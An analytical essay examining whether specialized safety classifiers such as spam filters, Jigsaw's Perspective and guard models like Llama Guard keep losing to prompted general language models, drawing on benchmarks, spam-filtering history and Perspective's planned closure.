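# Do Specialized Safety Classifiers Keep Losing to General Models?

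## What is a safety classifier, and what would count as losing to a general model?

A safety classifier is a program that sorts content into harmful and harmless, or into allowed and forbidden under a set of rules. Email providers run them on incoming mail to catch spam, publishers run them on reader comments, and AI companies run them on chatbot conversations, checking both what users type and what the chatbot replies. For most of their history, safety classifiers were specialized models that engineers trained mainly for this job. Now a general model such as GPT or Claude, trained to handle text of every kind, can do the same job if someone asks it whether a message is harmful. These general models improve quickly, mostly for reasons unrelated to moderation, and some researchers conclude that specialized classifiers will keep losing to them.

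The best-known version of the argument comes from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organization. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) treat catching misuse of a chatbot as a single ability to tell harmful content from harmless, however convoluted the wording. They reject dividing it into separate tasks, with one tool for hate speech and another for jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's safety training). Users can ask a chatbot about anything, so its safeguard has to handle any harm, including those that nobody listed in advance. After general models with a one-line instruction outscored the specialized products on the market in a test, the researchers concluded that "general capabilities, not handcrafted rules or specialized training" drive robust detection.

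Their title borrows from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn by trial and reward). Sutton concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation work best in the end, by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling cost of computing. Researchers tend to work as if their computing power were fixed, and if it were, building in human expertise would be nearly the only way to improve a system. Doing so helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then flattens, and an approach that scales up search or learning overtakes it. Chess programs built on human understanding of the game lost to the massive search that beat Kasparov in 1997. The same happened in Go twenty years later, and in speech recognition statistical methods displaced hand-built knowledge of words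 and the vocal tract.

The lesson fits safety classifiers less well than the borrowed title suggests. Sutton contrasts built-in human knowledge with methods that scale, not narrow systems with general ones. The machine that beat Kasparov was very narrow, and a spam filter that learns from millions of labelled emails is arguably on the winning side of his distinction. It isn't clear that large language models are. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised the point in the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton called it "an interesting question". He said the models use a lot of computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. So the essay gives the argument a name and a reason for suspicion, but the case has to rest on evidence about detection. That evidence is already less clear-cut than it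 looked in 2025. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with the original paper, reports that its results "refine rather than confirm" the bitter-lesson reading.

### From a text to a decision

Most classifiers output a score between 0 and 1, and whoever runs the classifier picks a threshold above which the score triggers some action. Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. With the threshold at 0.5, both go to the spam folder, but raising it to 0.95 means only the first one does, even though the model hasn't changed.

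Perspective, a free service from the Google unit Jigsaw, likewise scores comments for toxicity and leaves publishers to decide what to do with the scores. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as rudeness, disrespect or unreasonableness likely to drive someone out of a discussion. The comment software Coral set a default threshold of 0.8, according to Coral's *Toxic Comments*. If a comment scores above the threshold, the commenter gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version still scores above the threshold, it goes to a human moderator. Another site could use the same score to delete the comment outright.

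Getting a score from a language model takes an extra step. The model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words), and before each one it computes a number, called a logit, for every token it might write next. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual method, which is to take the logits for "safe" and "unsafe", ignore the rest, and rescale the pair so that they sum to 1.

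p(unsafe) = e^z(unsafe) / (e^z(safe) + e^z(unsafe))

If "unsafe" has a logit of 3 and "safe" a logit of 1, the score is about 0.88. An operator who sees only the model's written verdict cannot compute the score, and so cannot adjust the threshold for calling something unsafe.

### Four kinds of classifier

The simplest classifiers start with no knowledge of language and learn only from their training examples. The spam filter in Google's example is a logistic regression. It learns a weight for each feature of a message, such as the presence of a certain word, then adds up the weights and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Such a model takes very little compute to run.

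Engineers can build a safety classifier by fine-tuning an encoder, which is a language model that converts text into numbers representing its meaning and doesn't write anything. Google's BERT is the standard example. The encoder has already learned from a large body of ordinary text, and fine-tuning trains it further on labelled examples of one task. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes BERT-based classifiers as the kind of tool the industry relied on for years, but notes that people have to label thousands of examples by hand and that the models tend to miss sarcasm and coded insults. Still, in *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026), a fine-tuned encoder outperformed several much larger safety judges on data unlike its training set, though it scored below the strongest ones.

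Guard models are built from full language models, the kind that write text. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe an early and much-copied one they built at Meta. They thought the moderation services of the time were unsuitable for chatbots because each enforced one fixed policy, ran on a small model and did not distinguish users' requests from assistants' answers. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on roughly 10,500 labelled prompts and responses. Llama Guard takes a conversation and a taxonomy, which is a list of six harm categories with descriptions. It writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, adds a line with the codes of the categories violated.

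The remaining option is a general model with no extra training for the job, only instructions. These can be as simple as CeSIA's request to classify a prompt as harmful or benign, or they can contain a platform's full rulebook, which is known as policy prompting. This approach is attractive because when the rules change, someone can edit the prompt instead of retraining the model. But the model may not apply the rules faithfully. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that a policy in a prompt can never fully govern a model's behaviour, however good models become.

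Several products don't fit neatly into either the specialized or the general category. Llama Guard already let users substitute their own categories of harm. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models as fine-tuned versions of its general gpt-oss models, and they take any policy a developer supplies at inference time. *CourtGuard* (2026) lists the smaller one under "policy-following models", separate from both static guards and general models used as judges. Other detectors add no separate model, such as the methods *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes, which look for safety problems in the chatbot's own internal activity.

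How systems are labeled can change the result of a comparison. Mariaccia and colleagues counted Nvidia's NeMo as a specialized system, although it was GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt. They also described Anthropic's constitutional classifiers as in line with the generalist approach, although Anthropic had fine-tuned those models to work as filters. It is more consistent to classify a system by the purpose of its final stage of training. By that test, the constitutional classifiers, Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard are all specialized, and NeMo is a general model. Without a rule like this, the bitter-lesson claim can't be refuted, because its defenders could credit the success of any guard built on a language model to the language model.

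### Counting the errors

Suppose a service handles a million messages, 1% of them harmful, and its classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 19,800 | 28,800 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 970,200 | 971,200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall, which some papers call the detection rate, is the share of harmful items that the classifier catches, here 9,000 of 10,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, here 19,800 of 990,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 9,000 of 28,800, or about 31%. Precision is low despite the high recall and low false-positive rate because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging 2% of them produces more than twice as many false flags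 as correct ones.

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, hides this completely. It comes to 97.9% in the example, and a program that never flagged anything would score 99%, which is why Google advises against the measure when one class is rare. Researchers often report the F1 score instead, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

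For the million messages, F1 is 0.46. On a test set where half the items are harmful, the same classifier's precision rises to 98% and its F1 to 0.94. An F1 score therefore means little unless the reader knows what share of the items is harmful. Recall and the false-positive rate do not depend on that share, so they carry over better from a benchmark to live traffic, provided the messages are similar.

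In this example, lowering the false-positive rate would improve precision far more than raising recall. Perfect recall would raise precision only from 31% to 34%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise it to 82%. Benchmarks are poorly suited to measuring differences that small. For example, the main test of chatbot inputs in BELLS-O has 1,100 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, a system that wrongly flags none of the 300 could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 1%, which would mean up to about 9,900 wrong flags in the million messages.

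Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is right 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence is overconfident by 15 points. The standard measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, with more weight for fuller bins. Liu and colleagues measured nine guard models this way and found them generally overconfident. Even the best averaged an error of 14.4% on user prompts, where anything above 10% usually counts as poor. This matters because when nearly every score is close to 0 or 1, moving the threshold changes very little, and an operator who wants fewer false alarms has no good way to get them. A guard can also have a high F1 score and still be poorly calibrated. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration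 error of 34.9%.

All of these are measurements at one moment. Drift is change over time, either in the content a classifier receives or in the rules it should apply. For example, slang changes or a platform rewrites its policy on nudity, but a model with frozen weights does not change.

### What losing can mean

The most natural sense of losing is lower accuracy on the same items. Even this is hard to establish, because the two models must also be applying the same rules. Perspective has no category for self-harm, as Inan and colleagues pointed out, so a test full of posts about self-harm would penalize it for missing content it wasn't built to detect. The test's labels may also be unreliable. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, the automated judges agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement), and a gap of a point or two between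 models means little when the labels are that inconsistent.

A classifier can also lose on value, which weighs accuracy against cost and speed. Waibl and colleagues compare two hypothetical systems. One detects 95% of harmful items at a dollar per call with a three-second delay, and the other detects 90% at a tenth of a cent with a delay of a tenth of a second. Over the million messages above, the more expensive system would catch 500 more harmful ones and cost $999,000 more, or about $2,000 for each extra catch. That price is justified for some dangers but not for rude comments. A classifier that narrowly loses on accuracy can still win on value. In *AdaGuard* (2026), a guard with 4 billion parameters scored 88.2 on a test with changing policies, and a general model with 26 billion scored 88.8. Few operators would run a model with six times as many parameters to gain 0.6 points.

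Replacement in deployment is different because it reflects what people chose to run. On the support page *Google Perspective API*, staff at Discourse, which makes forum software, advise moving from Perspective to the company's own tools built on general language models. They say these tools offer similar detection with more flexibility and lower cost, but they don't claim higher accuracy. Perspective is also closing, so this was not a free choice between two working products.

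That closure is an example of withdrawal because demand fell. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw set 31 December 2026 as the service's last day, explaining that AI had evolved and there was now "less demand for a standalone tool". It cited no test in which another model had beaten Perspective. Evidence of one kind of loss is weak evidence of another, because an owner may well shut down a classifier that is still the most accurate of its kind if customers now get something adequate bundled with a product they already pay for. A mediocre filter can also stay in use for decades because it costs almost nothing to run.

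### Which models to compare

A result also depends on which general model the guard is compared with. Comparing a guard with its own base model isolates the effect of safety training, because the two share the same size, architecture and original training data. *CourtGuard* tested one such pair, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and the plain gpt-oss-20b. If the base model wins, the extra training did not help on that test. This comparison can't show whether guards become outdated, because the underlying model is equally old in both.

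Comparing a safety classifier with the best general model of its day helps a company choose among the products available that year. But the two differ enormously in size and cost. Inan and colleagues chose the smallest Llama 2 model partly to keep running costs down, so losing to the largest model of 2023 would have reflected that choice at least as much as any weakness of specialization.

The claim that specialists "keep" losing implies that they age, which only a comparison between an old guard model and a newer general model can show. The claim also needs a starting point, because a guard that trailed general models at release and still trails them was weak from the start. The age of the test items matters too. A frozen guard's score on a fixed set of items never falls, so it loses ground there only when rivals improve. Drift appears only on new content or under new rules.

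Published tests rarely separate the effects of a classifier's age, its size and the rules it has to apply. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tests Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, alongside Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. Meta had tuned Llama Guard 4 to its own harm categories, but the researchers used the rules of the social network Bluesky instead. If Llama Guard 4 does badly in such a test, possible reasons include its age, its smaller size and the unfamiliar rules.

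## What replaced what in spam filtering?

Spam filters have been in use longer than almost any other safety classifier, so if specialized classifiers keep losing to general models, the pattern should appear in the history of spam filtering. Engineers have changed the core method several times since the 1990s. For each change, we need to know whether the replacement was a general model or another filter trained on spam.

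### From rules to word counts

The earliest filters used hand-written rules. In the version described in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (Tang and Li, 2025), each rule looks for a pattern, every match raises the message's score, and a message that passes a threshold counts as spam. Rules that looked for words like "free" worked until spammers disguised the words. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (Bhowmick and Hazarika, 2016) lists disguises such as "f-r-e-e" and an invisible HTML comment in the middle of the word. Somebody then had to write a new rule and everybody else had to install it, so the rules were always behind the spammers, as *Spam Statistics Package*, the manual page for a filter that runs inside a text editor, points out.

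The successor was naive Bayes, a statistical method that learns from sorted mail which words indicate spam. Mehran Sahami and colleagues published such a filter in 1998, though theirs still combined word counts with hand-picked features. The idea reached a wide public in August 2002, when the programmer Paul Graham reported in *A Plan for Spam* that he missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000, with no false positives. That December, in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, Graham (2002) reported receiving about 45 spam messages a day, of which roughly one a week, or about 1 in 315, reached his inbox.

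The user sorts old mail into spam and legitimate, and the program counts how many messages in each pile contain each word. When a new message arrives, the program adds up the evidence from its words as log-odds:

log [P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The first term on the right is the odds that a message is spam before the filter considers its words. Each word then adds to the total if it is more common in spam and subtracts if it is more common in legitimate mail. The method is called "naive" because it treats words as independent of one another within spam and within legitimate mail. Words aren't actually independent, so the final probabilities tend to be too extreme, but the filter can still classify most messages correctly.

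Suppose each pile holds 1,000 messages, which makes the first term zero, and a message arrives that reads "free prize tomorrow".

| Word | Spam messages with it | Legitimate messages with it | Ratio | Natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 200 | 20 | 10 | +2.30 |
| prize | 100 | 5 | 20 | +3.00 |
| tomorrow | 10 | 80 | 1/8 | −2.08 |

The logs sum to 3.22, which means odds of 25 to 1, or a 96% chance of spam.

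Naive Bayes was an extremely specialized filter, since it learned only from one person's mail. But its way of learning was more general than earlier methods, because nobody had to specify what spam looks like. The programming blog Coding Horror, in *Some Plan(s) for Spam*, quotes Graham on why he had avoided statistics for so long: "I got addicted to trying to identify spam features myself". His explanation is close to the bitter lesson that Sutton described in an essay seventeen years later.

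### Spammers adapt and users report

A spammer who knows that a filter adds up word scores can easily attack it by hiding incriminating words or adding innocent ones. A filter that has never seen "f-r-e-e" gives it no score, so the odds of spam in the example fall from 25 to 2.5, a 71% chance. Adding two words that are each ten times more common in legitimate mail would instead cut the odds from 25 to 0.25, a 20% chance. A filter with a 90% threshold would let both versions through.

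Bhowmick and Hazarika call the second trick Bayesian poisoning. In experiments they review, Lowd and Meek found naive Bayes extremely vulnerable to added "good words", even when the spammer got no feedback about which messages had arrived. Graham seems to have been too optimistic in doubting that the trick would work well. He reasoned that the most innocent words in anyone's mail are things like friends' names and office jargon, which differ from person to person and which a spammer can't see. Results varied by product, with random dictionary words fooling the SpamBayes filter but not a rival, CRM114. Poisoning can also do damage later, because a user who marks a padded message as spam teaches the filter that its innocent words are suspicious, and the filter may then start to flag real mail.

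Retraining kept these filters useful. As Willison (2002) noted in *A plan for spam*, Graham's filter learns from users who mark messages as spam or legitimate, so every correction adds a training label at no cost to the operator. After a few reports, "f-r-e-e" becomes stronger evidence of spam than "free", because hardly any honest sender spells it that way. Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining also made good-word attacks less effective. According to Coding Horror, POPFile, a filter of this kind, reached 95% accuracy within a day and nearly 99% after two months. In January 2003, bugbear announced *Plan for Spam, Version 2* on the technology forum Slashdot. The new version, which mainly differed by labeling each word by its context, missed only 2.5 spam messages in 1,000, half as many as before, although spam had become harder to filter since the summer. These are enthusiasts' reports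 rather than controlled tests, but they all suggest that a small filter could keep up with spam if somebody kept correcting it.

The next text classifiers were also specialized filters. They were linear models closely related to naive Bayes, such as logistic regression and support vector machines (SVMs). Unlike naive Bayes, they learn all the word weights together, so two words that always appear as a pair no longer count double.

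Sender reputation changed spam filtering more, because it gave filters evidence from outside the text. *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, Google, 2022) lists the signals Gmail uses: the sender's IP address and domain, whether bulk senders authenticate themselves, and what users do with the mail. Spammers can reword a message in seconds but need time to build a good sending history.

Sender reputation also complicates comparisons between filters and language models. In 2022 Republican party committees complained to the US election regulator that Gmail's filters favoured Democrats, citing a study by North Carolina State University. In its legal reply, Google (2022) objected that the researchers had not examined IP addresses, domains or authentication, and so had not measured how the filters work on most mail. Google had an obvious interest in making this objection, but it is sound,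 and it also applies to benchmarks in which a language model receives only the text of a message. The reply adds that when a user moves a message to the spam folder, Gmail generally sends later mail from that sender there too. Whether a newsletter is spam can therefore depend on the user, and no model could determine that from the newsletter alone.

### What Gmail runs

Tang and Li note that Yahoo Mail and Outlook, like Gmail, have long relied on machine learning. Google's public statements about Gmail describe the later changes in some detail.

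By 2015 Gmail was using a neural network, which learns combinations of features that a simple sum of weights misses. According to Schick (2015), Google used it for certain kinds of messages, such as phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or installing malware. Spam already made up less than 0.1% of what reached inboxes, which Google attributed partly to users' labels. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* describes a later addition, a dedicated model that delays fewer than 0.05% of messages for a closer phishing check. Google added both of these specialized models to its existing filters without replacing them.

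In 2023 Google replaced the vectorizer in its spam classifier, the part that turns text into numbers for a neural network. Engineers designed the new one, RETVec, to withstand spammers' tricks such as invisible characters and homoglyphs (letters that look alike but have different codes). Google (2023) reported that the spam detection rate rose by 38% over the baseline, the false-positive rate fell by 19.4%, and the model's use of TPUs, Google's AI chips, fell by 83%. The 38% presumably describes this one classifier, since Gmail as a whole was already blocking more than 99.9% of spam, by Google's account, and couldn't have improved by that much. Google didn't publish the classifier's starting rate. RETVec's word-embedding model has only about 200,000 parameters, and it let Google shrink the larger network behind it. One of Gmail's biggest reported improvements of recent years therefore came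 from a smaller component built specifically for this problem.

Language models arrived at about the same time. OODA Loop quotes Google as saying that it "built custom LLMs" (large language models), trained them on the latest spam and phishing, and first deployed them in late 2023. A year later, Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (Wen, 2024) reported that a new language model trained on phishing, malware and spam "alone blocks 20% more spam than before". The model also reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day, which may matter as much as the blocking because the filters learn from user reports. Another new model supervised the existing defences, evaluating hundreds of signals whenever they flagged a risky message. The spam-trained language model is still a specialized classifier, even if the underlying model is general.

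The older parts were still in use in 2025 and 2026. When the head of the US Federal Trade Commission revived the complaint about bias in August 2025, Google again pointed to signals such as whether people mark an email as spam, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). According to Google's undated page *Built-in security keeps you safer from scams and fraud*, machine learning finds patterns that suggest a scam, while language models quickly recognize new trends.

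Google's *Incident affecting Gmail* (2026) reports that a brief fault on 24 January 2026 set off a flood of repeated requests that overloaded Gmail's spam checking for almost five hours. Some users saw banners warning that Gmail hadn't scanned their messages. Engineers added capacity to the "spam classification services" and to a separate abuse-detection service, and switched off one message-analysis feature to reduce the load. Google didn't name the models involved, but Gmail's spam filtering plainly relies on dedicated services.

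The volume of email helps explain why. According to a Google statement from May 2026, reposted by Tax Heal as *How Google protecting you from scams and fraud*, Google blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day, or about 170,000 a second. If a general model cost a hundredth of a cent per message, reading just the blocked mail would cost about $1.5 million a day.

In October, Moon (2026) reported in *Android will use Gemini to warn you about scammy messages* that Android phones would use Gemini, Google's general model family, to alert people to scam messages. The feature is a warning on phones, so it doesn't show that Gemini is replacing Gmail's filters.

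### Prompted models against trained ones

A company's account of its own product can't show how a general model would have done with instructions alone. Salman and Basta (2025) made that comparison on text messages in *SpaLLM-Guard*. Their main test set had 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages from a collection spanning 2012 to 2023. They tested several language models with instructions alone (zero-shot) and with a few labelled examples added (few-shot), then fine-tuned three of the open models on tens of thousands of messages. The results for GPT-4 and Mixtral, a much smaller open model, show the pattern.

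| Method | Model | Spam caught | Legitimate messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | GPT-4 | 85.69% | 0.20% |
| Instructions only | Mixtral | 91.95% | 16.82% |
| Ten randomly chosen spam examples | GPT-4 | 74.87% | 0.10% |
| Ten randomly chosen spam examples | Mixtral | 95.35% | 45.14% |
| Selected examples and step-by-step reasoning | GPT-4 | 96.10% | 0.90% |
| Selected examples and step-by-step reasoning | Mixtral | 94.75% | 17.29% |
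| Fine-tuning | Mixtral | 98.15% | 0.96% |

Salman and Basta tried six models with instructions alone, and none kept both kinds of error under 5%, their threshold for satisfactory performance. Adding random examples made GPT-4 worse, but carefully selected ones helped it a great deal. The researchers found good examples by trial and error on a set of 400 messages, repeating the search until accuracy stopped rising, so GPT-4's best result probably overstates its accuracy a little.

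The fairest comparison is between GPT-4 at its best and the fine-tuned Mixtral, because their false-positive rates are almost the same. GPT-4 missed 3.9% of spam, while Mixtral, the smaller model, missed 1.85%, about half as much. But fine-tuning did not always produce a lower miss rate than GPT-4's best, since the larger of two Llama 2 models still missed 9.5% of spam after the same fine-tuning.

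All these models date from 2023 and 2024, and current general models would very likely do better with instructions alone. The table also leaves out cost. A test comparing the accuracy and cost of a 2026 general model and a working mail filter on the same mail would be more useful than any of these results, but nobody seems to have published one.

To test drift, Salman and Basta trained older kinds of filter on an SMS dataset released in 2012, then tried them on messages from 2020 to 2023. An SVM that had caught 98% of spam from the old dataset caught 7.2% of the newer spam. The best of the older designs, two small neural networks, caught 29.2%. None of these filters wrongly flagged more than 1.6% of legitimate messages, so an operator who watched only for complaints about lost messages would not have noticed the decline.

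Mixtral, fine-tuned on the same old dataset, caught 81.10% of the newer spam. With five recent spam messages added to its prompt, it caught 92.80%, and its false-positive rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.5%.

Three of the older filters have identical scores on the old data, to two decimal places, and two of them also match on the new data, which looks like a copying error. The collapse is still believable, because Salman and Basta cite a separate study in which a BERT-based filter trained on the same old dataset fell from 99% accuracy to 60% on recent spam. Mixtral came out in December 2023, so its general training may well have included text about the scams of 2020 to 2023, an advantage that a filter would not have against future spam.

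### Which bitter lesson?

The history of spam filtering mostly supports Sutton's argument. Filters that learned from mail replaced hand-written rules, and models first trained on huge amounts of general text later held up better than models trained only on spam. In the drift test, the SVM and Mixtral were given the same set of old training messages, so most of the gap between 7% and 81% must come from Mixtral's earlier general training. General training also helps against disguised words. Salman and Basta misspelled and respaced the key words in spam, which in earlier work had lowered older filters' accuracy by more than 40 points, and GPT-4 did no worse than on the unaltered messages. RETVec is a partial exception to Sutton's pattern, since its design improved accuracy while using less computation.

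In spam filtering, each successor was another model trained on spam. Training Mixtral on spam cut its false alarms from 16.82% to 0.96% and raised its recall. Email therefore gives little support to Mariaccia and colleagues' claim about chatbot misuse, that general capability drives detection. Much of the change at Gmail was also not a full replacement, because Gmail has kept using reputation signals and user reports through several generations of text classifier.

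This doesn't prove that specialized filters would win everywhere. Email suits them unusually well because hundreds of millions of people label spam for free and have good reason to. Chatbot operators have no equivalent, since someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon won't report the request. A specialized guard therefore has to get its fresh examples some other way.

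## Did language models overtake toxicity classifiers?

Perspective, Jigsaw's service for scoring comments, is probably the most closely studied safety classifier outside email. Publishers have used it since 2017. It is due to close on 31 December 2026, but Jigsaw hasn't said that general models overtook it on accuracy. Perspective has done better than prompted models in some tests and worse in others.

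### What Jigsaw built

The first version learned from hundreds of thousands of comments labelled by human reviewers. It scored a new comment by its similarity to comments that people had called toxic, according to Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*. The New York Times was an early tester. A team there read every comment before publication, about 11,000 a day, so the newspaper could open only about 10% of articles to comments. It later tripled that number of articles, according to Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI*.

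A Perspective score estimates the probability that a reader will find a comment toxic. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that Jigsaw used almost 9,000 raters to label one public dataset, showing most comments to between 3 and 10 raters and a few to many more. If 7 out of 10 raters object to a comment, a model trained on these labels should learn to score it near 0.7. The score doesn't measure severity, so a mild insult that everyone recognizes can score higher than a vicious remark that half the raters don't understand.

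In 2022 Jigsaw rebuilt its Perspective API service around one small multilingual model. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the model, which reads raw bytes instead of looking words up in a fixed vocabulary, so misspellings and emoji cause fewer problems. Jigsaw first trained it to fill in missing stretches of text, with half the text taken from the multilingual web and half from a private collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. Jigsaw then fine-tuned it on 38 million labelled records derived from comments that customers had sent in. The model has only 102 million parameters because the service had to answer quickly.

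On test data from the same traffic, covering twelve languages, the new model averaged 0.910, where 1 is perfect. mT5, a general multilingual model with 278 million parameters, averaged 0.906 after the same fine-tuning. In English, a BERT model that Jigsaw had pretrained on comments did slightly better than either. So by 2022 Perspective was itself a kind of language model, and the general models that might have overtaken it differ mainly in that they are far larger and take instructions.

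Jigsaw (2021) announced that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day, and later reported almost two billion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, attribute Perspective's popularity to its free access, its response time of a tenth of a second, and Google's reputation. Once the main benchmarks used it, researchers also had to use it to get comparable results.

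Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it or tried to outperform it, 50 used it to measure the tone of online discussion, 29 used it to filter training text for language models, and 61 used it to grade what language models write. The remaining 18 critiqued it.

### Why Perspective is closing

Jigsaw attributes the closure to a change in its mission as well as to evolving AI and lower demand. It stopped accepting requests for access in February 2026 and offers no direct help with migration. The notice contains no usage figures, so it is hard to tell where the demand went.

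Some customers evidently switched to general models. But Hartmann and colleagues point out that since 2024 platforms have also cut their moderation staff and loosened their content rules, so part of the drop in demand may reflect less interest in moderation of any kind. Switching also hasn't been easy for everyone. On Discourse's support forum, one user wrote that Gemini Flash 2.0 wasn't good enough for their community and that Perspective was the only toxicity tool they had. Another user replied that this Gemini model was several versions behind and suggested a current one.

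Perspective's closure will also make old results impossible to check, because nobody outside Google has the model. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can at least compare future classifiers with it.

### What Perspective got wrong

Perspective scores a short text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. As a result, according to studies collected by Hartmann and colleagues, it flags people who quote or answer hate speech, and members of a minority who use a slur among themselves, but misses hateful remarks that depend on background knowledge. One study found that Perspective reads only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation. A general model could handle context better, but only if the operator includes the conversation in the prompt.

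Its best-known fault concerned identity terms. In an early evaluation, Jigsaw found that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" received high toxicity scores. The company had already checked the raters' labels for accuracy. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a second audit found that this happened because most of the training comments that mentioned race, religion or gender were toxic. Even if every label was right, the model would still learn to treat the word "gay" as evidence of toxicity. Jigsaw published the problem and ran a public competition to fix it, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare for a commercial provider. Other disparities remained. In a 2021 test that they cite, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

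Jigsaw also retrained the model without always telling users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings that researchers use to see whether a language model will continue them with something toxic. Perspective had scored the set in 2020. When the researchers scored the same openings again in February 2023, the number above the toxicity threshold fell by 49%, by their account. (The counts they print, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, work out at 46%.)

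They then rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a Stanford benchmark that used Perspective to rank models by toxicity, which produced 24 changes of rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its outputs were the same.

Jigsaw's retraining of Perspective was a serious problem for researchers, since two papers could report different results only because they had used Perspective in different years. Retraining is still desirable for publishers, and it kept spam filters useful. Jigsaw could have served both groups by numbering its versions and letting users choose one.

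### Perspective against prompted models

The most realistic test uses ordinary posts instead of ones that researchers picked because they looked hateful. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) drew 240,000 tweets at random from a single day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labeled each tweet, and on average only 0.7% were hateful.

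The researchers compared Perspective with open classifiers trained on hate speech and with two small general models, Llama 3.1 and Aya 23, given only instructions. They scored each by average precision, which is precision averaged over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.7 out of 100 here.

| System | English | French | German | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 10.1 | 37.7 | 18.8 | 34.1 |
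| Best open classifier | 9.0 | 16.0 | 19.3 | 11.6 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 4.6 | 7.3 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Aya 23 (8 billion parameters) | 3.5 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 7.6 |

All of these systems scored poorly. On the usual academic datasets, Perspective scored 58.9 in English, almost six times as high. The systems often confused hate speech with ordinary rudeness, which is much more common. Of the 50 tweets that the best model for each language or country rated most hateful, about a third on average were offensive but not hateful. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that none of these systems should remove posts without human review.

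Still, Perspective beat the academic classifiers in every language in the table except German, and all the specialized systems beat the prompted general models. Those models dated from 2024 and were small because the researchers had limited computing power. The result shows that small general models had not overtaken Perspective by then, but it doesn't show how a frontier model would have performed.

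Larger models do much better in two 2026 studies of material that is hard for an outsider to understand. For *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected posts from Reddit and the Chinese network Weibo about otome games, which are romance games made mainly for women. Two long-time players labelled 4,308 posts. The researchers gave each general model the same type of prompt, with five examples and a request for reasoning.

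| System | F1 on Weibo | F1 on Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.15 | 0.08 |

DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini easily beat Perspective, even though Zhang and colleagues chose the Perspective thresholds that gave the best F1 on these same posts. They seem to have used the posts to choose the prompt too, so the general models' scores are probably also a little high.

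The general models also differed widely from one another. On Reddit, GPT-4o caught 10% of the toxic posts, while the smaller and cheaper GPT-4o mini caught 78%. Nine in ten of GPT-4o's flags were correct, which suggests that it applied a much stricter standard. If general capability drove detection, as Mariaccia and colleagues argue it does for chatbot misuse, the larger model should have done better. The sample had fewer than 100 toxic Reddit posts, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance.

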